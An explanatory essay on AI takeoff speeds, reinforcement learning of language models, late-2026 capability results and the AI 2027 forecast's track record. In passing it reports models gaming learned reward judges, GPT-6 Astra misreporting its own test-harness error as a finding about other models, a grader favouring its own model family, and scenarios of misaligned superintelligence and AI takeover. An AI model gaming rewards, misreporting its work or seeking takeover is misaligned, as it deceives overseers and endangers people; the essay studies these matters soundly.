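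Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be quick. Ngo describes it as much faster than any mainstream view predicts. Christiano also still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Tom Davidson had forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. The word "slow" is also misleading because, on Christiano's view, AI changes the world sooner, while it is still fairly weak. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast".

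### How the predictions have fared

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored each of the two men's predictions by asking whether later events would have more surprised someone who held Yudkowsky's view or someone who held Hanson's. Five of the predictions were relatively easy to judge.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
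| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

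The overall verdict slightly favored Hanson, but readers disputed some of the scores. One pointed out that two language models can learn from each other's outputs but have no good way to exchange their internal representations, and that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. Another noted that smaller models were starting to match predecessors ten times their size, which would be evidence for the importance of algorithms. The case for Hanson on computing power is stronger if it is limited to how much hardware the advances required. Yudkowsky had thought that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, and had pictured a small team building one in a basement, but the laboratories that made the advances needed enormous amounts of hardware.

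The systems that became general were language models, large neural networks that learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written. Hanson was right that they would need a great deal of content, although AlphaGo Zero had seemed to show that human knowledge was dispensable. But their design is simple, and one network can write, translate and program without a separate component for each. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented below Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. An off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised algorithms at their own tasks, without extra training for those tasks.

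Hanson had put hope in Cyc, whose staff entered facts by hand. In 2011 Yudkowsky had described an AI that would download content from the Internet and absorb it very rapidly, which is much closer to how the models got their content. The assumption that AI systems cannot quickly absorb written knowledge has turned out to be false. Skills that people learn only by practice, and facts that nobody has yet discovered, are a harder test of how quickly AI systems can learn. Hanson's estimate of centuries also looks far too long.

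Another reader of the scoring judged that Yudkowsky was clearly right about short timelines and very general designs, and that Hanson was clearly right about massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This seems fairer than a single ranking, because each man was clearly wrong on the point the other got right.

No project has yet pulled far ahead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stayed close together, and improvements have spread between projects much as Hanson expected. Progress has been rapid, but it has not come in one big leap. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. All this counts against a local takeoff while people do most of the research. It is weaker evidence about the case Yudkowsky had in mind, in which AI systems do most of it, because a lead of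 a few months could then matter far more. Also, step 3 requires only that the takeoff outpace people's ability to adapt, and a takeoff shared by many companies could do that too. At the end of the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky remarked that even shared growth would leave behind those with "biological brains that couldn't be upgraded".

Christiano's prediction is still unresolved. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 459* that most economic data in June 2026 showed nothing especially unusual, and that people working in AI could not reconcile this with what the technology can do. A slow takeoff by Christiano's definition needs about four years of growth near 19% a year, and the sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time there is for that growth to happen first. If superintelligence arrived within the next few years and output then doubled within a year,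 the takeoff would probably count as fast, even though AI systems had improved gradually and publicly.

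## Language models trained by trial and error: whether the method spread beyond games

Step 2 of the argument extends AlphaZero's success from board games to research, engineering, persuasion, business and war. The first AI systems broad enough to attempt most of these activities were language models, which learned mainly by imitating human text. Since 2024 developers have also trained them by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, so AlphaZero's general approach has now been tested outside games.

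### Trial and error on text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. Developers first train a base model by adjusting its parameters so that it gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of writing. Given a mathematics question, a base model may write a correct solution, a wrong one or a list of further questions, since human text contains all three.

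Reinforcement learning then makes correct solutions more common. A well-documented early case is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that the company started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates solutions that people have written. DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

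In each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and gave a reward for correctness. It gave another for putting the working and the answer in the right places. Each answer then received an advantage, which compares it with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

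The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Two further terms keep the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, but only 4 are correct. Those 4 get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from that question.

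To see what this does to the probabilities, imagine that the model begins with method A 25% of the time and method B 75% of the time, and that A always works and B never does. Let z be the logarithm of the odds of A, which starts at ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. Raising z slightly changes the log probability of choosing A at a rate of 0.75, and of choosing B at a rate of −0.25. Weighting these rates by the advantages and averaging over the group gives

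(4 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 12 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 16 = 0.43

With a step size of 1, z rises to −0.67 and the probability of A rises to 34%. The next two steps raise it to about 45% and then 58%. Real steps are far smaller, and no label marks which tokens made up the choice of method. Those tokens gain probability because they occur more often in correct answers.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both scores after training are well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

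### How close this is to AlphaZero

| | AlphaZero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human starting data | None | 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books |
| Reward | The result of the game | A match with a known answer, or passed tests |
| Simulator | The exact rules, for practice and for look-ahead | None for mathematics; a computer that runs the code for programming |
| Source of practice | New games against itself | About 200,000 questions, used 1.6 times on average |
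| Amount of practice | 44 million games of chess | About 5.3 million answers |
| Length of task | One game | One answer of up to 65,536 tokens |

The starting data matter most. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because two equally bad players still produce winners and losers, and it could learn from each result. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve a contest problem, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. R1-Zero sometimes succeeded from the start because it had already been trained on human text.

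AlphaZero and R1-Zero were both rewarded for results that could be checked. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training. But R1-Zero got less information from each attempt than AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's search provided a better target for every move, whereas R1-Zero received a single advantage for its whole answer. If an answer contained a good idea but ended with an arithmetic mistake, training would make both less likely.

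The time a task takes already limited the method in 2025. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long, and its finished model, R1, was not much better at software engineering than the company's previous model. People also had to collect the questions and answers used to train R1-Zero, whereas AlphaZero had needed no such data because it learned by playing against itself.

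### The era of experience

Three months after R1-Zero, David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed extending the method much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. They proposed this because progress from human data alone is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the idea to Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which is that methods that learn using a lot of computing eventually beat methods built on human insight. Silver and Sutton's essay also builds on a recent example in mathematics, a DeepMind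 program called AlphaProof that learned to prove theorems, according to Crouse (2025) in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*.

Outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton suggest basing the reward on measurable consequences. An assistant that helps someone get fit, for example, could take its reward from the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. This would supply a score without a human judge, but slowly, because fitness changes over weeks. The program also couldn't have the person repeat the same month 16 times and compare the results.

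R1-Zero only partly fits the thesis. It learned from its own attempts, but those attempts initially imitated human text, and people had chosen the questions. Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly around a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about the venture.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

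AlphaGo Zero found sequences of moves that experts had missed for centuries. In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether reinforcement learning can similarly take language models beyond what they learned from human text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that it had only made models better at finding solutions that their base models could already produce.

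Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an invented test of two problems, the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt, the average rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

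Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. When the researchers read the working for the hardest school-level problems that the base model had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers did add new kinds of reasoning.

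DeepSeek's account partly supports this. The company says its base model had been trained on a lot of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and could therefore generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Whether a solution was "already in the base model" depends on how many attempts one allows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number, even random tokens would contain the right answer. By that standard AlphaZero learned nothing new either, since an untrained network gives every legal move some chance and could in principle play any game that the trained one later won. A limit of a few hundred attempts is more informative. Still, a solution that would take a base model a billion attempts is out of its reach in practice, so if training makes that solution appear once in ten attempts, the model has gained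 an ability in any sense that matters to step 2.

The order of the problems may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that presents problems in a planned sequence. This could work because the model learns nothing from a group of 16 failures, but practice on easier problems can raise its chance of solving a hard one until some attempts succeed. The 2025 results are good evidence about models and training runs of that size, but they don't show the limit of what the method can do.

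### Mathematics and physics in late 2026

Language models have since gone beyond the human text they started from. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is li(x), the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x. Riemann stated his conjecture in terms of the zeros of a function, but it is equivalent to a limit on the error of this estimate. For every x from 2,657 upwards,

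|number of primes up to x − li(x)| < √x × ln x / (8π)

There are 78,498 primes up to one million. The estimate is about 78,628, so the error is 130, and the formula allows an error of up to 550. Checks like this can never cover every number, so mathematicians needed a proof.

Alpöge directed the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Proof checkers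 cannot establish whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Experts have to confirm this themselves, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, and two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it as a proof of the classical conjecture. Nobody has a readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) recounts that Alpöge called his own attempt to write one an "unreadable travesty of slop" after it passed 250,000 pages.

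Lean therefore gives an exact verdict in mathematics, as the rules do in chess, even on an argument that no person could follow from beginning to end. In this case, a skilled mathematician chose the problem and guided the work. But *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have solved open problems when prompted by people with no formal expertise in mathematics.

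Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. One problem required finding a paper about black holes in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four and solving them numerically, which took one of the researchers about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 of the 50 right without hints, at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers initially marked several more answers wrong, but then found errors in the specialists' solutions. Without web search, the model still solved 46, which suggests it had memorized much of the literature.

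AI agents did much worse on whole research projects. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. An agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, then has to survey the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers match the reference values and an AI grader finds no fatal flaw in the research. The researchers tested 22 models, some at two levels of effort, and gave each version three attempts at every task. No version passed more than 46 of its 168 runs, or 27%. People who examined GPT-6 Astra's runs found that weak rigour and a lack of expert intuition did more harm than gaps in knowledge.

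The two results are compatible because a calculation with a known answer comes late in a physics project. Someone first has to choose a worthwhile question and turn it into something that can be calculated. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original one proves too hard. They could not quantify this, and it may already be changing. In October they wrote that agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the field, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

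### Puzzles and office work

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. MindStudio, a software company that analysed the earlier GPT-6 Astra, says the adapted set-up preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Some of the rise therefore comes from better memory during a game, but even the standard score is far above what the leading models managed eight months earlier. ARC Prize warned that mastering the test does not prove general intelligence. The test also covers only games, where each move has an immediate effect and failure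 has no lasting consequences.

Ordinary office work is closer to step 2. The research group Epoch AI tested models on 11 of its own tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet, and no model did well enough for Epoch to hand over a task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, still produced a cluttered chart.

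The next models did no better by the strict employee standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them in November, and none met that standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

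"None" makes the models look worse than they are, because Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the set once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch may drop other tasks in the same way as models master them. By contrast, in the same October newsletter that announced the failed automation, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best models had gone in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

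Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this profile "jagged", meaning expert in many things but well behind people in parts of the same tasks. Mollick adds that the weak spots are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

### Tasks without a clear score

Trial and error needs a score, and most of the work that brings people income or power has no clear one. A natural objection to step 2 is that this explains the unevenness. But many of these tasks have some part that a computer can score.

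| Task | What a computer can score | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| Writing software | Whether it passes the tests | Whether it meets the client's needs and is easy to maintain |
| Breaking into computers | Whether the intruder got in | What to do with the access |
| Diagnosing illness | A match with the diagnosis in a past case | Examining and treating the patient |
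| Persuading people | Clicks, purchases and survey answers | Lasting trust |
| Running a company | Profit, after months or years | What other decisions would have earned |
| Waging war | The result of a simulated battle | How a real enemy behaves |

Some activities that confer power give quick feedback. An attempt to break into a computer system soon succeeds or fails, and an attacker can rehearse on copies of the target's software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. Small acts of persuasion also get quick feedback. Founding a company or winning a war gives slow feedback, and the circumstances never repeat exactly.

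A checkable score does not guarantee skill either. Software comes with tests, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering while setting a record in mathematics. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on a test of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, but that software engineering was still a weak point.

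Developers can respond to the objection by creating a score for tasks that lack one. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek trained a second network on 66,000 pairs of answers, each labelled with the better answer, and used its ratings as rewards. This improved R1, but the company used such ratings only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them can lead the model to game them. Detailed marking schemes can also provide a score. You and colleagues built theirs for testing, but a developer with thousands of similar schemes could train on them. The schemes take considerable work, since physicists had to write and review each one. AI graders also have biases. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded some of the papers, it was more lenient towards models from its own family.

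If skill transfers from tasks with a clear score to tasks without one, developers may not need to score everything. DeepSeek's records contain a fairly direct test of this. The company trained an intermediate version of R1 by reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. Its score rose from 59% to 74% on the mathematics contest and from 66% to 71% on graduate-level science questions, but fell from 77% to 73% on a test in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests. A later stage, which included rewards for answers that people would prefer, raised that last score from 76% to 92%. In early 2025, skill spread to neighbouring subjects with definite answers but hardly at all to work that depends on a reader's judgment.

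The 2026 results allow a more favourable answer. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones, as the objection predicts. But Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher on Epoch's work tasks than Fable 5.1 had a month earlier. Anthropic may have trained the newer model on similar work, in which case the gain reflects better scoring and not transfer. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what the company trained it on.

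The argument for step 2 can also work without full transfer. A company could use AI systems for the calculations, code and proofs, and have people choose the problems and judge the results, as Alpöge did. This would give the company much of the power that comes with superhuman skill, and people would stay in control as long as their judgment remained better than the machines'. To surpass people across the tasks in step 2, the systems themselves would also have to acquire that judgment, which Epoch's staff and the physicists still found to be their weakest area in the autumn of 2026.

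## AI 2027: a dated forecast of superintelligence and how it has fared

Most arguments about superintelligence give no date, which makes them hard to test. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that five writers published in April 2025, describes the next few years of AI in short, dated instalments, with figures for benchmark scores, computing power, money and the speed of research. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

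The scenario covers both the timeline (when AI systems reach a given level) and the takeoff from there to superintelligence. Step 3 of the argument concerns takeoff, but the timeline also matters because it determines how long people have to prepare.

### The scenario

AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. In the scenario, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in mid-2025. By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on the largest data centres ever built, and it concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026 that help makes its algorithms improve 50% faster. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI projects.

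In *AI 2027*, superhuman coders follow in early 2027. By the middle of that year, AI agents make OpenBrain's research ten times faster. They produce a superhuman AI researcher and then, by December, a superintelligence whose goals differ from what its makers intended. The scenario has one ending in which the race continues and a more hopeful one that branches off from it.

In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that when they published AI 2027, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for all this to happen. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of happening, were later.

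### Extending a trend in task length

The first big milestone is the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI system that a company could use to run 30 agents for every research engineer it has, on 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

Their simpler model relies on measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. From 2024 onwards they doubled about every 3.5 months, though that figure came from few data points. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt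 (2025) later put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, or 4.5 months.

If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every T months, it reaches H after

T × log₂(H / H₀) months

Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours, requires about 7.4 doublings. That takes 52 months at 7 months per doubling and 30 months at 4. Counting from March 2025, the slower trend gets there in July 2029 and the faster one in September 2027.

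Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months and a stricter standard of 80% reliability, at which the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was a month and a half of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough for real work, but that this corresponded to about ten years on METR's tasks.

They also gave a probability of 40% to 45% to an accelerating trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case n doublings take

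4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (250 hours) | 10.0 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| Unlimited | Infinitely many | Never | 45 months (December 2028) |

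The full model added about four months for making the systems fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better systems than they release. It also accounted for AI speeding up its own development along the way. Both forecasters' median dates fell in 2027.

Their second model started from RE-Bench, a numerically scored METR test of AI engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores and projected that AI systems would reach the level of the best people during 2026. They then added months for each gap between the test and the actual job. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. These add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 rate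 of progress, compared with 75 for the estimates from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Most of these figures are judgments with very wide ranges, such as Lifland's range of 0.8 to 45 months for working without ready-made tests.

### The dispute over the curve

In 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a long critique of both models. The most damaging objection was that the accelerating curve becomes infinite on a fixed date wherever it starts. With the settings above, an AI that could manage only one-second tasks in March 2025 would reach ten-year tasks in 42 months, only five months later than one that started at 15 minutes. This suggests that the forecast date depends mostly on the choice of curve and very little on the present ability of AI systems.

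An AI that outdid people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the idea isn't absurd in itself. Lifland and Jurkovic also had a reason to expect acceleration. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan one month's work can usually plan two. They acknowledged that this might not carry over to AI systems, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Even if the trend does accelerate, this reasoning doesn't show that the rate should be 10%.

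In response to titotal, the forecasters agreed that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical run of the model, withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration, and thought it plausible that RE-Bench should not be in the model at all. They defended their guess at the highest possible RE-Bench score, arguing that fitting no curve would be worse. Another critic argued that people tend to discover new gaps once AI systems have crossed the old ones. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for anything overlooked, including such gaps, but past experience offers little guide to how long that allowance should be.

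In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added their own correction, for an error in the model's code. In their example, AI progress halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times its normal speed, but the error made it 3.06 times. The error had shifted the model's median by about nine months.

### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has repeatedly revised its forecasts and has also changed the milestone. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would choose to keep over its entire human research staff, even if that staff were the best in the world.

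AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both of the original models and put full automation of coding three to five years later than they had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier. New METR data led Kokotajlo to cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At 4 months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

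By August the group relied mainly on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, rather than on time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does, which concedes much of titotal's case. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. On those estimates the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Two other methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

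The latest revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such an acceleration at under 4%.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 |
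| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's two models move from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

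In November the authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Since August their forecasts have been conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down.

Updating a forecast on new evidence is sensible, and the group explained each change. But its dates moved later by years and then earlier again within 18 months, so they are uncertain by at least the size of those shifts. The forecasters' own ranges reflect this. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

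### The milestones due so far

The early predictions did well. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, found that essentially everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In their August review, they estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included.

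| Due | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes algorithms improve 50% faster | In February the authors put AI's effect at 17% of what they had predicted |
| Early 2026 | The best model is bad at video games it hasn't played | True of the ARC-AGI-3 games in March, but much less so by November |
| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese models are six months behind | About four months on Epoch AI's index, which may understate the gap |
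| Mid-2026 | The Chinese government starts merging AI research | No sign of it by August |
| Mid-2026 | The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers | The authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI could not |

Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level in February and later exceeded it. The authors' biggest error was about public attention to AI, which did not rise in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

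The 17% is important because it measures AI's effect on research, which drives everything the scenario describes for 2027. That effect was far behind the scenario, while benchmark scores and data centre construction had pulled the average up. By November the position had reversed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, on METR's estimate, AI's contribution to progress at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this change is real, and part comes from the difficulty of measuring the effect.

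### Other forecasters

In March 2025 a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level in all areas. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, connects their doubts to diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data. The survey question was about a method and included no date. Developers have since changed the method by adding much more reinforcement learning, so later progress is not evidence for or against the researchers' view.

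In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of dated AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were the furthest off, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was already $100 billion in July. AI experts came closer but also underestimated progress. Todd had been more bullish than most, yet he had predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

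According to Todd, company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anthropic had forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued was unlikely. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred for most of its first 18 months, but its error was smaller than that of the superforecasters, who predicted progress that was too slow.

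Some people who used to expect slower change have moved closer to the scenario. Paul Christiano, who had defended a slow takeoff against Yudkowsky, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in a podcast the same month Christiano thought a takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. These are forecasts of takeover, so they also depend on the systems' goals. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

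### What the record is worth

A prediction that comes true supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories made it less likely. Suppose someone gives superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance. They think the benchmark and revenue figures seen so far had an 80% chance of occurring if it is coming by then, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Seeing the figures should raise their 20% to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.29

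If they had given the figures only a 10% chance in a world without early superintelligence, the answer would be 0.67. Todd's scoring is therefore some evidence for early superintelligence, because it suggests that most people found the figures surprising. But someone who expected rapid progress in software and mathematics, followed by slow progress in everything else, has seen little to change their mind.

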